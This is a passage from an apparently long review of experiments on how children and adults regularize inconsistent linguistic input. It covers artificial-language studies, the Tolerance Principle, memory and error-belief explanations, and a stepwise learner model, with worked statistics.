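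The ratings make it less likely that these children thought determiners were wrong. On a 4-point scale, the children in the 60% group without competitors gave an average of 3.54 to sentences with the determiner in its proper place and 2.52 to sentences without one. Four of these seven children never used a determiner themselves, yet they almost certainly shared the preference, because the paired t statistic was 6.41, and seven differences can't give a value above 6 unless all of them favor the determiner. These four children had noticed that determiners belonged in sentences but still didn't say them. Bare nouns may have been easier to produce after so much drilling.

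The same ratings suggest that the children had lost some of the detail in their input. They rated sentences with no determiner, which they had often heard, no higher than sentences with the determiner before the noun (2.50), which they had never heard. Adults rated the two kinds 3.06 and 1.50, respectively. In the 2009 analysis, which added the groups with competing determiners, the children's ratings were closer to the adults'. The children apparently recognized competing determiners that they did not use. Hudson Kam and Newport left open whether children regularize their knowledge of a language or mainly their speech.

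### One set of children or two

The 2005 paper also reports an experiment with children, but it is probably not a separate confirmation, because its participants seem to be included in the 2009 paper. It describes 15 children and 8 adults who learned Sillyspeak with *po* after either 100% or 60% of nouns. Their results match the corresponding rows of the 2009 table exactly, down to the one child in the 100% group who used *po* only in transitive sentences. Both papers' acknowledgments also list the same six childcare centers. Neither paper explicitly states that the participants are the same people, but together the two papers probably describe 30 children and 16 adults, not 45 and 24.

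If the groups do overlap, the children who heard the two kinds of input also differed in age. The 15 children in the 2005 paper averaged 6 years and 4 months. For all 30 to average 5 years and 10 months, the 15 who heard competing determiners must have averaged about 5 years and 5 months, almost a year younger. Fourteen of those 15 were systematic, compared with 5 of the 7 older children who heard the determiner alternate with silence. Any effect of the kind of input therefore can't be separated from an effect of age.

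### How far such small groups can be trusted

Only four adults and seven or eight children learned each version of the language, so one person can change the result. In the 2005 paper, the direct comparison between children and adults who learned Sillyspeak was not statistically significant. It became significant (p < .002) only when Hudson Kam and Newport replaced those 8 adults with adults from the larger experiment, who had learned from films and for longer. When the determiner was sometimes omitted, 5 of 7 children and 2 of 4 adults were systematic, so the two groups hardly differed.

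The evidence for an age difference comes mainly from the groups that heard competing determiners, where 14 of 15 children were systematic and none of the 8 adults were. Across all three inconsistent versions, 19 of 22 children were systematic, compared with 2 of 12 adults. If age made no difference, that split would arise by chance about once in 9,000 tries (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). The test treats each child as an independent case, but the children learned in small groups and repeated sentences aloud in front of one another, so some may have picked up a habit from another child. Hudson Kam and Newport also examined individual patterns after the averages had shown no effect of age, which gave them more chances to find a difference, although their criterion was strict and they applied it equally to both ages.

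## Which inconsistencies do learners remove, and which do they copy?

Austin and colleagues taught children and adults a simpler language than Sillyspeak, with a determiner after every noun. In five sessions of up to half an hour, learners met five or six puppet animals, watched short films of the puppets dragging or ramming each other, and repeated a sentence about each film. On the last three days, they also described new scenes. The table shows how often they used the dominant determiner.

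| What learners heard | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% and 33%, at random | 86% | – | 67% |
| 67% and 33%, fixed by the noun | 67% | – | 70% |
| 60% and 40%, at random | 73% | 60% | 63% |
| 40%, 20% and ten others at 4% each, at random | 81% | 49% | 45% |

### Rare forms and unpredictable forms

The first two rows come from one experiment. Some learners heard the two determiners vary at random. For the rest, four of the six nouns always took the common determiner and two always took the rare one, so the rare determiner was just as rare but fully predictable from the noun.

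Of the 15 children who heard the random version, 11 ended up using the common determiner every time or all but once. They were more uniform than the children in Sillyspeak, most of whom did not settle on the main determiner. The 13 children who heard the fixed version kept both determiners. On the last day, they chose the right one for 86% of the nouns that took the common determiner and 81% of those that took the rare one.

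Children dropped the rare determiner only when they couldn't predict it. If they had dropped it because they heard it too seldom, they should have dropped it in both versions. Keeping both determiners was also correct in the fixed version, where a child who used only one would have used the wrong one with a third of the nouns. But six pairs of noun and determiner are few enough to memorize, and Austin and colleagues did not test the children on new nouns.

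### Dominant without a majority

With a 60/40 split, the younger children regularized less. They used the dominant determiner more than they had heard it (p < .03), but the difference between them and adults fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07). Five of the 14 settled on the dominant determiner, and a sixth tied determiners to particular nouns.

The 7- and 8-year-olds averaged almost exactly 60%, and only one of the 16 followed a rule. This suggests that the tendency to regularize fades at about the age when children start school. But the published standard errors imply that the children's rates had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, compared with 9 for adults, so some were well above 60% and others well below.

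Austin and colleagues then asked whether a form has to exceed half of all uses before children will regularize it. They taught a language with 12 determiners, the most common of which followed only 40% of nouns. Five- and six-year-olds used it 81% of the time. In the 60/40 language, the determiner that followed 40% of nouns was the minority form, and children of the same age used it only about 27% of the time. Children heard these two determiners equally often, so the difference depended on how common each was relative to the other determiners in its language.

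Young children may favor the dominant form more when it is much more common than its closest rival. When it was twice as common, they used it 86% of the time in the 67/33 language and 81% of the time in the language with 12 determiners. When it was 1.5 times as common, in the 60/40 language, they used it 73% of the time. Three small groups are too few to establish a trend, and only 4 of the 11 young children in the last experiment used the dominant determiner all or nearly all of the time.

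Adults used determiners about as often as they had heard them, even when there were 12. In contrast, adults in Hudson Kam and Newport's earlier study, who learned a language with one main determiner and several less common ones, used the main one more often than they had heard it. Austin and colleagues point out that the main determiner in that language had a 60% share, while each of the others had less than 20%.

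A family that Ross studied suggests that children can build on even rarer forms. Sarah, a deaf girl, learned American Sign Language only from her hearing mother, who produced the required motion morphemes about 15% of the time and otherwise varied a great deal. At 10, Sarah produced them 76% of the time. As with Simon's handshape for planes, a form this rare can still be the most common one if the errors are scattered across many different forms.

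### Partly predictable forms

Most variation in real speech is partly predictable. Hudson Kam (2015), in *The impact of conditioning variables on the acquisition of variation in adult and child learners*, studied how children learn this kind of variation. Some children heard a determiner after 75% of subjects and 25% of objects, while others heard one after 60% of nouns regardless of their role. The children made both languages more regular, but they changed the partly predictable one less.

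However, these children had not learned the actual pattern. *Acquiring variation in an artificial language* (Samara, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reports that they used determiners no more often with subjects than with objects, though some used them more in intransitive sentences, which have no object. That may have been a reasonable approximation. If the 75% rate applied to all subjects, nouns had a determiner 75% of the time in intransitive sentences, but only 50% of the time on average in transitive ones. The children may have noticed this difference and linked it to the type of sentence rather than to whether the noun was a subject.

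In each of three experiments by Samara and colleagues, 30 children aged 5 or 6 and 30 adults learned short sentences from two cartoon characters, Henry and Katie. The nouns were English, and each was followed by one of two meaningless particles. The researchers varied how well the speaker predicted the particle. In the first experiment, Henry always used one particle and Katie the other. In the second, each speaker preferred a different particle and used it 75% of the time. In the third, both speakers used the two particles equally often. The two particles were equally common overall in all three experiments.

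When the speakers were perfectly consistent, children who completed sentences for them chose the right particle 84% of the time. When the speakers were 75% consistent, the children's choices matched the speaker's preference 53% of the time, which was no better than guessing. The children had learned something, because they did slightly better than chance (56%, p = .029) when they only had to pick the sentence that suited the speaker. Adults reached 62% on both tasks by the last day, short of the 75% they had heard.

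Samara and colleagues also counted the learners whose final productions were more regular than expected by chance. Some of these learners favored one particle throughout, and others chose the particle according to the noun.

| How often each speaker used the preferred particle | Children favoring one particle | Adults favoring one particle | Adults tying particles to nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
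| 75% | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| 50% (no preference) | 20 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

Both age groups regularized less when the particle was perfectly predictable, but partial predictability made little difference to the children. Austin and colleagues describe this study as showing much stronger regularization when nothing predicted the particle than when the speaker's identity partly predicted it, but the numbers of children who regularized, 20 of 30 and 18 of 30, are not significantly different (p = .59).

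Neither particle was more common overall, so a child who favored one was not following a majority. Favoring one made the child's speech more consistent but no closer to either speaker's. Nearly half of the adults in the third experiment also departed from random variation, by inventing links between particles and nouns.

The children regularized less than those in Austin's study, and in each experiment only 5 of the 30 used only one particle on the last day. The familiar English nouns may have made the task easier. More exposure also helped. In the third experiment, the number of children who regularized fell from 26 on the first day to 20 on the fourth, although there was no pattern to discover.

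### Dialect variation that children do learn

Outside the laboratory, children have years to learn partly predictable variation, and many succeed. In 1989 the linguist William Labov described David, a 7-year-old in Philadelphia who sometimes dropped the last sound of words like "west" and "sand", as adults there do. Chen and Schuler note that David, like his parents, dropped the sound more often before a consonant such as *t* or *s* than before a vowel, and more often in casual conversation.

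Children learn such patterns piece by piece. Samara and colleagues report that the 6- and 7-year-olds in Labov's study had learned some of the adult tendencies but not others. Roberts found that 3- and 4-year-olds in Philadelphia already followed some of the grammatical and sound-based tendencies but did not adjust their speech to how formal the situation was. In a Scottish study of 29 children aged 2 to 4, even the youngest followed the linguistic patterns in their caregivers' speech, but only those over 3 varied their speech with the situation, and only for some forms.

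Social patterns are harder to interpret because children from different groups may hear different speech. In one study, parents used more standard pronunciations with girls than with boys. A girl in such a family could sound like the women around her just by using each pronunciation as often as she heard it, without knowing that women and men speak differently.

Variation can also delay children's learning. Speakers of Chilean Spanish sometimes drop the plural *-s*, which speakers of Mexican Spanish consistently pronounce, and Chilean children take longer to learn the plural. Regularization may be a stage in learning variation. In *Age Effects in the Acquisition of Phonological Variation*, Sneller and Newport extended the artificial-language experiments to speech sounds, and Austin and colleagues report from this line of work that young children regularize first and later learn when each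 form is used. If so, a week-long experiment may end before children have finished learning.

### Cases that break the simple rule

Chen and Schuler list several findings that conflict with the idea that children copy variation when something predicts it and regularize the rest. Children regularized partly predictable variation in the experiments by Hudson Kam and by Samara and colleagues. Hendricks and colleagues found in 2018 that children can also learn variation that nothing predicts. Adults often match both kinds. Over generations, languages lose or change predictable variation too.

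Children will even change a pattern that has no variation. Culbertson and Newport (2017), in *Innovation of Word Order Harmony Across Development*, taught a language that always put adjectives on one side of the noun and numerals on the other. Adults reproduced this perfectly. Children typically put both kinds of word on the same side, and did so consistently. They were as likely to put the noun first as last, so they were not just falling back on English. These children replaced a correct rule with a simpler one that was wrong, which is the opposite of what Simon did with most of his parents' signs.

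English-speaking children do something similar when they say "goed". Each verb has a fixed past tense, so the verb predicts it completely, but a child who hasn't yet learned "went" has no way of knowing that. Predictability seems to help only once the learner has found the pattern. The dissertation *Regularization and probabilistic learning in the acquisition of linguistic variation* (2023) similarly reports that both children and adults were more likely to regularize when they could not find the pattern behind the variation. In the same work, adults, but not children, matched a variable pattern more accurately when several speakers shared it.

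Learners may also be more likely to remove variation that looks like a mistake. Chen and Schuler taught 134 adults a written language with one plural marker used 60% of the time and four used 10% each. The adults regularized more only when the rare markers looked like typing errors and the instructions also said that a hurried earlier participant had written the sentences. In a spoken version, adults regularized more when markers resembled slips of pronunciation, whatever they had been told about the speaker. It is not yet known whether children use such cues when they learn grammar.

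### How many exceptions can a rule have?

Children who say "goed" have heard plenty of irregular verbs and still apply "-ed" to new ones. The linguist Charles Yang proposed a formula for how many exceptions a rule can have before learners stop extending it to new words. He calls it the Tolerance Principle. If a rule could apply to N words and e of them are exceptions, learners will treat it as productive, meaning that it covers new words, only if

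e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from an argument about speed. Suppose a speaker finds a word's past tense by searching a mental list, starting with the most frequent word. Without a rule, all N words are on the list. With a rule, only the exceptions are, but the speaker has to check every exception before applying the rule to a regular word. A rule therefore saves time when there are few exceptions and wastes it when there are many. The formula gives the approximate break-even point if word frequencies follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on.

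With nine words, the limit is 9 divided by ln 9, or about 4.1, so a rule can have four exceptions but not six. Calculating the search times directly supports the same conclusion. Searching all nine words takes 3.18 steps on average. With a rule and four exceptions, it takes an average of 1.92 steps to find an exception and 4 to reach the rule. Weighted by the number of words of each kind, the average is 3.08, which is slightly faster than searching all nine words. With six exceptions, the average rises to 3.63, so memorizing every word is faster.

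The limit on exceptions grows more slowly than the vocabulary. A rule can have 4 exceptions among 10 words, 21 among 100 and 144 among 1,000. Yang counted 1,022 past-tense verbs in a large collection of speech to children, of which 127 were irregular. The limit for 1,022 verbs is 147, so "-ed" is productive. Of the eight verbs ending in "-ing", such as "sing" and "bring", only three change to "-ang". The other five exceed the limit of 3.8, so "-ang" is not productive, which fits the finding that children very rarely extend irregular patterns to other verbs.

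### Testing the limit on children and infants

In *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, Schuler, Yang and Newport (2016) taught 15 children and 20 adults a language with nine nouns. In one version, five nouns took the plural marker *ka* and each of the other four had its own marker. In the other, three took *ka* and six were exceptions. The regular nouns were the most frequent, so *ka* appeared in 75% of plural sentences in the first version and 58% in the second. The learners then had to form plurals of nouns they had met only in the singular.

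| Version | Children's use of *ka* on new nouns | Children who always used *ka* | Adults' use of *ka* on new nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 regular nouns, 4 exceptions | 92% | 6 of 7 | 65% |
| 3 regular nouns, 6 exceptions | 17% | 1 of 8 | 52% |

Adults used *ka* at a rate fairly close to what they had heard, but the children, with six exceptions, mostly left new nouns unmarked, although *ka* was still much more common than any other marker. Dominance was enough for young children to regularize when several determiners competed for the same noun, but not here, where each noun had a fixed marker and learners had to decide whether to extend one marker to new nouns. The children were also 7½ on average, about the age at which those in Austin's experiments had stopped regularizing.

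The results fit the Tolerance Principle but also a simpler rule: learners generalize a pattern if it covers most of the words. *Ka* covered five of nine nouns in one version and three of nine in the other. Shi and Emond (2023), in *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, separated the two explanations. They played Russian sentences to 48 infants aged 14 months who were not learning Russian. Each example of the rule was a three-word sentence followed by the same sentence with two words swapped, always the first two for some infants and the last two for others. An exception was a sentence with no swapped version. There were 16 items, for which the Tolerance Principle's limit is 5.77 exceptions. Half of the infants heard 5 exceptions and half heard 6, so most items followed the rule for both groups.

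Infants who had learned the rule should look longer when they hear new sentences with the unfamiliar swap. Infants who had heard 5 exceptions looked 2.3 seconds longer per trial. Those who had heard 6 looked 0.5 seconds longer, which was not significantly different from zero. The sixth exception apparently kept infants from learning the rule, as the formula predicts.

The evidence that the two groups really differed is weak. The reported p value of .04 is for a one-tailed test and would be about .08 with two tails. Shi and Emond calculate that the data are only about twice as likely if there is a difference as if there is none. They also combined these results with three earlier experiments and found that a sudden step at the predicted limit fitted the data better than a steady slope, but the step explained only about 7% of the variation between infants. The exceptions were also unusual because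 they failed to illustrate the rule but didn't contradict it.

### Objections to the principle

The argument about search time weights regular words and exceptions by their number, which assumes that both kinds are equally frequent on average. In the experiment by Schuler and colleagues, however, the regular nouns were the most frequent. If nine nouns follow Zipf's law exactly, and the five most common are regular and the other four are exceptions, using the rule takes about 3.7 steps on average and searching the full list takes 3.2. Memorizing would then be faster, but the children formed the rule anyway. The formula may therefore predict children's behavior correctly for some reason other than search time.

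Other models also assume that learners save effort. Braginsky's *Evaluating models of productivity in language acquisition* compares the Tolerance Principle with Fragment Grammars, in which the learner weighs the effort of storing forms whole against the effort of building them from parts. The sharp division between productive and unproductive rules doesn't describe adults well. Shi and Emond cite studies of English, Dutch, Hungarian and Russian in which adults extended patterns to new words to varying degrees.

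N can also be hard to determine. It should be the number of relevant words a particular child knows, but researchers usually have to estimate it from recordings of many families. With small vocabularies, a difference of one or two words can change the prediction.

### Exceptions and variation together

The principle was designed for words that either follow a rule or don't, and doesn't cover a noun that takes *ka* on one occasion and *po* on the next. Yue, Yang and Schuler (2025), in *Productively Unifying Exception and Variation*, propose applying the threshold to each form separately. If only one form passes, learners treat it as the rule and memorize the exceptions. If both pass, learners accept both, and only then learn how often to use each.

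An experiment tested this on 120 adults, 30 for each of four languages. Participants heard the plurals of eight nouns and only the singular of six others. *Ka* marked two thirds of the plurals in every language, but the number of nouns that took each marker varied. A noun that takes both markers counts in favor of both. With eight nouns, the limit is 3.8 exceptions.

| Nouns with *ka* only | Nouns with both | Nouns with *po* only | Exceptions to *ka* | Exceptions to *po* | Forms that pass |
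|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | *ka* |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | both |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | *ka* |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | both |

More adults used *ka* exclusively with the six remaining nouns when it was the only form that passed. The difference was significant both between the first two languages (p = .014) and between the last two (p = .035). If adults only matched overall frequencies, they should have treated these nouns alike in all four languages. According to the researchers' poster, *Regularization and probability-matching as generalization*, the last two languages were matched for entropy, so the difference between them was not due to one being more variable.

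The proposal explains why the same adults might regularize one language and match the frequencies of another. It doesn't yet explain how young children behave. In Austin's 67/33 language, both determiners occurred at random with every noun, so both would pass the threshold and children should have kept both, but most kept only one. Yue and colleagues suspect that how often learners hear each form accounts for the difference between children and adults, but they have so far tested only adults.

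## What in the learner produces regularization?

The Tolerance Principle predicts when learners will extend a form to new words, but it doesn't explain why a five-year-old who hears two determiners used at random often drops one while an adult keeps both. One long-standing explanation is that children remember less. Newport argued around 1990 that limited memory can help a language learner, an idea called "less is more". Learners with little memory should have trouble storing and retrieving forms that are rare or follow no pattern, and so fall back on the common one.

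### Limited memory

Some support for this comes from outside language. Ferdinand and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which people with a small working memory, the short-term store for information in use, overestimated how common the most frequent option was, while people with a larger working memory did not. But people who differ in memory may also differ in other ways, so a more informative test is to change how hard a task is and see whether behavior changes.

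According to Keogh, Kirby and Culbertson (2024), in *Predictability and Variation in Language Are Differentially Affected by Learning and Production*, Hudson Kam and Chang (2009) made it easier for adults to produce sentences in an artificial language, and the adults then kept closer to the rates at which they had heard each form. Hudson Kam and Chang reasoned that a speaker who has trouble finding words will keep using whichever form comes to mind most easily.

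Other experiments made learning harder and found no such effect. In *Adult language learners under cognitive load do not over-regularize like children*, Perfors and Burns (2010) gave adults a second task to do while they learned a language. The second task impaired their learning but didn't make them regularize more, and people with poor working memory didn't regularize more either. Perfors later ran seven experiments with different kinds of load during learning and again found no effect on regularization. In *Reconsidering Retrieval Effects on Adult Regularization of Inconsistent Variation in Language*, Hudson Kam (2019) got the same result with a much more complex language.

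These findings are compatible, because Hudson Kam and Chang changed the difficulty of speaking and the others changed the difficulty of learning. Poor memory during learning might also have no effect because random forgetting leaves the proportions of forms roughly unchanged. If a learner hears *ka* 60 times and *po* 40 times and forgets half of these at random, about 30 and 20 remain, so *ka* still has a 60% share. Perfors (2011) built a computational model to explain the absence of an effect, and concluded from this line of work that memory limits produce regularization only if the learner already prefers regular languages or forgets rare forms more readily than common ones.

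Extreme random forgetting could make a learner regular. A learner who remembers only three sentences has a 28% chance of remembering only one of the two forms (0.6³ + 0.4³), but with ten sentences the chance is below 1%. Such extreme forgetting is hard to reconcile with the evidence that people who regularize usually know about the other forms.

Adults doing a distracting task are also an imperfect substitute for children. Perfors and Burns conclude only that if "less is more" is right about children, the distracting task did not impair the relevant ability.

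### Knowing two forms and saying one

Hudson Kam and Newport left open whether children regularize what they know or mainly what they say. Schwab, Lew-Williams and Goldberg (2018) addressed this in *When regularization gets it wrong*, with 40 six-year-olds. An experimenter moved puppets in circles and said how a stuffed chicken would describe them, in sentences such as *moop dax mother*. *Moop* meant "moves in a circle", and one of two classifiers, *dax* or *po*, came before each noun. One classifier went with three female puppets and the other with three male puppets, and each also went with one object, a book or a ball. The children heard one classifier twice as often as the other, but each was correct for half of the puppets.

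Half of the children then had to describe the puppets. Seven of the 20 used the more common classifier every time. Four others used it on more than 69% of trials, the threshold for statistically distinguishing a preference from an even split. Six favored the *less* common classifier just as strongly, and only three used both regularly. On average, the group used the more common classifier 63% of the time, close to the 67% in the input, but few individual children matched the input proportions.

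Regularizing was a mistake in this language, because a child who used only one classifier would get about half of the puppets wrong. The children chose correctly for 59% of familiar puppets and 50% of new ones, while a group of adults scored 99% and 90%. The children had no trouble telling the puppets' sexes apart. In a control test, eight other six-year-olds used "he" and "she" correctly for every puppet.

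The remaining 20 children heard both versions of each sentence and chose which one the chicken would use. None of them favored either classifier by more than 69%, and they were right about 67% of familiar puppets. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the children who spoke were repeating themselves because saying a word makes it easier to retrieve the next time, an effect called repetition priming. A child who hasn't yet worked out when to use each classifier has little reason to switch.

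The even split in the second group is weaker evidence than it looks, since a child who guessed would also choose both classifiers equally often. These children were at chance on new puppets (46%), so they had not learned the rule about male and female puppets either. Their better performance on familiar puppets is stronger evidence, because guessing can't explain it. The children who spoke had practiced saying both classifiers just before the test, so they are unlikely to have forgotten that the second one existed.

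### Words and marbles

Adults, too, produce less variation than they know about. Ferdinand and colleagues showed 512 adults either marbles of two colors drawn from a container or an object with two made-up names. The two colors or names appeared in ratios from 5:5 to 10:0. Some participants tracked one container or object, and others tracked six. They then chose colors or names themselves, ten times for each item. The table shows how much of the variation, measured as entropy, they removed.

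| | One item | Six items |
|---|---|---|
| Marbles | no reliable change | 26% |
| Words | 28% | 53% |

People regularized more when they had more to keep track of, and also when they worked with words instead of marbles. The two effects were independent and roughly additive. People therefore seem to have a general tendency to simplify when a task is demanding, and a separate tendency that words bring out. They may expect an object to have one name without expecting a jar to hold marbles of one color.

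Afterwards, participants moved a slider to show how common they thought each color or name had been. Those with six items gave less precise estimates, but the estimates were no more regular than the input. In all four groups, participants' choices were more regular than their estimates. Because the estimates came last, any influence from the choices should have made the estimates more regular, which makes the gap more convincing.

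Participants made 570 sequences more regular, but in 150 of these they did so by overusing the less common form. They were more likely to do this when they had seen that form early on. As a result, average use of the dominant name did not rise, even though participants who learned names removed a lot of variation.

Trouble retrieving the second word also can't explain these adults' results, because the participants picked from two options on a screen and never had to search their memory for a word. It may explain regularization in the six-year-olds who spoke.

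### Remembering digits while speaking

To separate learning from speaking, Keogh and colleagues taught 173 adults the plurals of six animal names. Each plural took one of two markers, *mej* or *huv*, and the more common one made up 62.5% of the plurals. In one version of the language, the markers varied at random. In the other, four nouns took the common marker seven times out of eight, and the other two took the rare marker seven times out of eight. Some participants had to hold three digits in mind on every learning trial, some on every speaking trial, and some not at all.

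The overall variety of markers fell reliably only when people had to remember digits while speaking. It fell by 0.12 bits in the random version and 0.06 in the predictable one, and these declines did not differ significantly. Both are small compared with the input's entropy of 0.95 bits. Participants again chose words from a screen, and Keogh and colleagues expect memory load to have a larger effect when people have to come up with the words themselves.

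Learning instead tied the choice of marker more closely to the noun. After studying the random version, people estimated that the choice of marker depended on the noun, although it didn't. Having to remember digits during learning also made people's later choices depend more on the noun. One participant in this group believed that four nouns took only one marker and that a fifth took only the other. This person then used the two markers with almost the same overall variety as the input (0.94 bits), but mostly kept each marker to particular nouns. Ferdinand and colleagues couldn't have found this effect, because each of their objects had its own pair of names.

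Memory limits during learning therefore seem to matter, but not in the way "less is more" suggests. They led these adults to see patterns that weren't there, while load during speaking led them to drop a form. *Language adapts to pressures from production* (Keogh, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, separates the two effects in the same way.

### Does repetition make speakers more accurate?

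Keogh and colleagues also tested whether repetition priming alone could make speakers drop a marker. Their model represents each noun as an urn of balls, for example five marked *mej* and three marked *huv*. To produce a plural, the speaker draws a ball at random, says its marker, puts it back and may add more of the same kind. The model then removes the same number of balls as were added, at random. Adding balls therefore makes the marker just used more likely next time. In the best-fitting version, most speakers added no balls, while a minority added several and changed a lot. This resembled the experiment, in which many people coped easily with the digits and a handful ended up using only one marker.

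The urn makes speakers more consistent, but it doesn't favor the common marker on average. Suppose a speaker adds four balls each time. The expected share of *mej* rises from 62.5% to 75% if the first draw is *mej*, and falls to about 42% if the first draw is *huv*. Weighted by the chance of each draw, the average is still 62.5%. Speakers who continue until only one marker is left will settle on *mej* 62.5% of the time and on *huv* 37.5% of the time. If *mej* is correct, these speakers are perfectly consistent but, on average, no more accurate than their teacher.

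This is close to what Schwab's six-year-olds and Ferdinand's adults did, since many individuals became more regular but the group averages hardly moved toward the dominant form. But it can't explain why the five- and six-year-olds in Austin's experiment used a determiner 86% of the time after hearing it 67% of the time, or why Simon outscored his parents on motion and location. Those learners must have had some tendency to favor the dominant form.

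### Beliefs about the teacher

A learner who thinks the rarer forms are mistakes has a good reason to favor the dominant one. But adults in laboratory experiments often assume that the variation has a hidden cause. One of Perfors's participants thought that the language marked all shiny things in the same way, although the markings were random. People who make this assumption may keep reproducing the variation for fear of getting the language wrong.

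*Probability matching vs over-regularization in language* (Perfors, 2012) compared two groups of adults who learned the same written labels. Each label ended in one affix 60% of the time and in each of four others 10% of the time. One group expected to use the labels to communicate with a partner, and their pay depended on how well both understood. The other group read that the labels came from an earlier learner who might have made errors. The first group roughly matched the input, and the second used their favorite affix significantly more often (p = .029). In the second group, some people regularized strongly while others still matched the input.

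The two groups differed both in how much pressure they felt to be correct and in what they believed about errors, so this experiment can't show which difference mattered. *Adult regularization of inconsistent input depends on pragmatic factors* (Perfors, 2016) reports two further experiments and concludes that both mattered. Adults match the input partly because they assume its variation is predictable and partly because they think their task is to learn it. Removing either assumption made them regularize more.

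Perfors's participants regularized less when they expected to communicate, whereas adults in other experiments have regularized more when they did communicate. Perfors's participants didn't talk to each other during learning or the test, so they couldn't settle on shared forms. Expecting to communicate only gave them a reason to worry about giving the right answer.

A warning about errors had less effect when people had to learn a grammatical rule. In Chen and Schuler's written task for adults, the warning increased regularization only if the rare plural markers also looked like typos.

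In the spoken task, 79 adults learned from a speaker called Mari. The instructions described her either as a native speaker who almost never made mistakes or as someone who had started learning the language a month earlier and made many. The description strongly affected how participants rated her command of the language but had no significant effect on how much they regularized. They did regularize more when the rare markers resembled mispronunciations, such as *ga* and *ha* for *ka* (p = .002).

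It isn't clear that these participants were reasoning about mistakes. Chen and Schuler point out that people might have recognized the odd markers as errors and mentally corrected them, disregarded them, or misheard them. Someone who misheard half of the rare markers as *ka* would have heard *ka* 80% of the time instead of 60%, and could then appear to regularize just by matching what they heard.

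Whether the same holds for children remains to be shown, although 3- to 5-year-olds do prefer to learn new words from native speakers.

### An illustrative calculation

Probability theory can show how much a belief about errors ought to matter. The following example is invented and doesn't model any of the experiments. A learner hears ten sentences, each with form A or form B, and considers two hypotheses:

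- Hypothesis 1: the teacher always intends A but says B by mistake 10% of the time.
- Hypothesis 2: the teacher really uses both forms, at an unknown rate. Before hearing any sentences, the learner considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely.

Suppose nine of the ten sentences have A. Under hypothesis 1, the probability of that exact sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. Under hypothesis 2, it is the average of r⁹(1 − r) over all rates r from 0 to 1, which is 1/110, or about 0.009. The sequence is about four times as probable under hypothesis 1, so the learner has reason to treat the single B as a slip and always use A.

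With six A's in ten, the probability is 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.00005, under hypothesis 1 and 1/2,310, or about 0.0004, under hypothesis 2. The evidence now favors hypothesis 2 by about 8 to 1, because four mistakes in ten are many more than we would expect from a teacher who errs 10% of the time. So an adult who hears a form in 60% of sentences and reproduces it at that rate may be drawing a sensible conclusion.

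The conclusion changes if the learner expects the teacher to make mistakes 40% of the time.

| Sentences with A | Learner expects 10% errors | Learner expects 40% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 4.3 to 1 for "A is intended" | 2.3 to 1 for real variation |
| 6 of 10 | 8.1 to 1 for real variation | 2.8 to 1 for "A is intended" |

A prior preference for regular languages, as Perfors describes, can also change the outcome, but more evidence soon outweighs it. A learner who expects 10% errors and initially thinks hypothesis 1 is ten times as likely as hypothesis 2 will still slightly favor hypothesis 1 after hearing six A's in ten sentences. After 12 A's in 20, the learner will favor hypothesis 2 by about 13 to 1. Children in the experiments heard far more than 20 sentences, so if those who regularized a 60/40 mixture reasoned this way, they must have expected a great many errors.

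A learner who correctly infers what the teacher intends may still not reach the target. Simon's parents presumably intended the vehicle handshape they used most often, which was the wrong one.

### A rule that overshoots

Simon may not have needed any beliefs about his parents' reliability. Mandelshtam and Komarova showed that a learner following a simple rule can surpass its source. When there are two forms, A and B, the learner has a position X on a scale from 0 to L and uses A with probability X/L. It moves up one step each time it hears A and down one step each time it hears B, unless the step would take it off the scale, in which case it stays where it is.

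If the source uses A with probability ν, greater than one half, the learner moves up more often than down and spends most of its time near the top. In the long run, each position is λ = ν/(1 − ν) times as likely as the one below it. For a source that uses A 60% of the time, λ is 1.5. Averaging over all positions gives the learner's long-run use of A:

P = 1 + (1/L) × [(L + 1)/(λᴸ⁺¹ − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)]

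Mandelshtam and Komarova prove that P is greater than ν whenever ν is above 50% and the scale has more than one step, and that P approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. The table gives some values from the formula.

| Steps (L) | Source uses A 57% | Source uses A 60% | Source uses A 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 59% | 63% | 75% |
| 8 | 71% | 78% | 91% |
| 20 | 85% | 90% | 96% |
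| 100 | 97% | 98% | 99% |

By the same arithmetic, if the source uses a correct form less than half the time, the learner will use it even less. If A is correct but makes up 40% of the input, a learner with eight steps will end up using it 22% of the time. With three or more forms, hearing one raises its probability and lowers the probability of the others. In simulations, even when no form had a majority, the learner still used the most common form more often than the source did.

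Mandelshtam and Komarova compared the model with Simon by plotting his scores in the seven categories of morpheme against his parents' average scores. They fitted one curve for two forms and another for three. They describe the results as "roughly in the ball park" and caution that each score averages over several morphemes.

The formula for two forms fits some of the individual figures reasonably well. With eight steps, it turns 70% into 91%, about the improvement Simon made on motion and location. It also turns his parents' 57% use of the wrong vehicle handshape into 71%, close to Simon's 73%. These matches are only modest support, since any rule that amplifies the dominant form by a similar amount would fit about as well. A learner with eight steps would also learn very fast. If the source uses a form 70% of the time, the learner needs only about 20 examples to go from never using it to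 always using it. Such fast learning is hard to reconcile with Simon still catching up at age 7, which Mandelshtam and Komarova consider plausible.

Mandelshtam and Komarova emphasize that their learner has no built-in ideas about which patterns languages contain, but the fixed size of its steps does give it an inductive bias. Suppose a learner uses A 60% of the time, as its source does, and always moves by 10 percentage points. It gains 10 points with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4, so on average it gains 2 points per sentence and keeps climbing. An equally simple learner might instead move a tenth of the remaining distance toward 100% or 0%. It would gain 4 points with probability 0.6 and lose 6 with probability 0.4, for an average change of zero, so it would copy its source's inconsistency rather than remove it.

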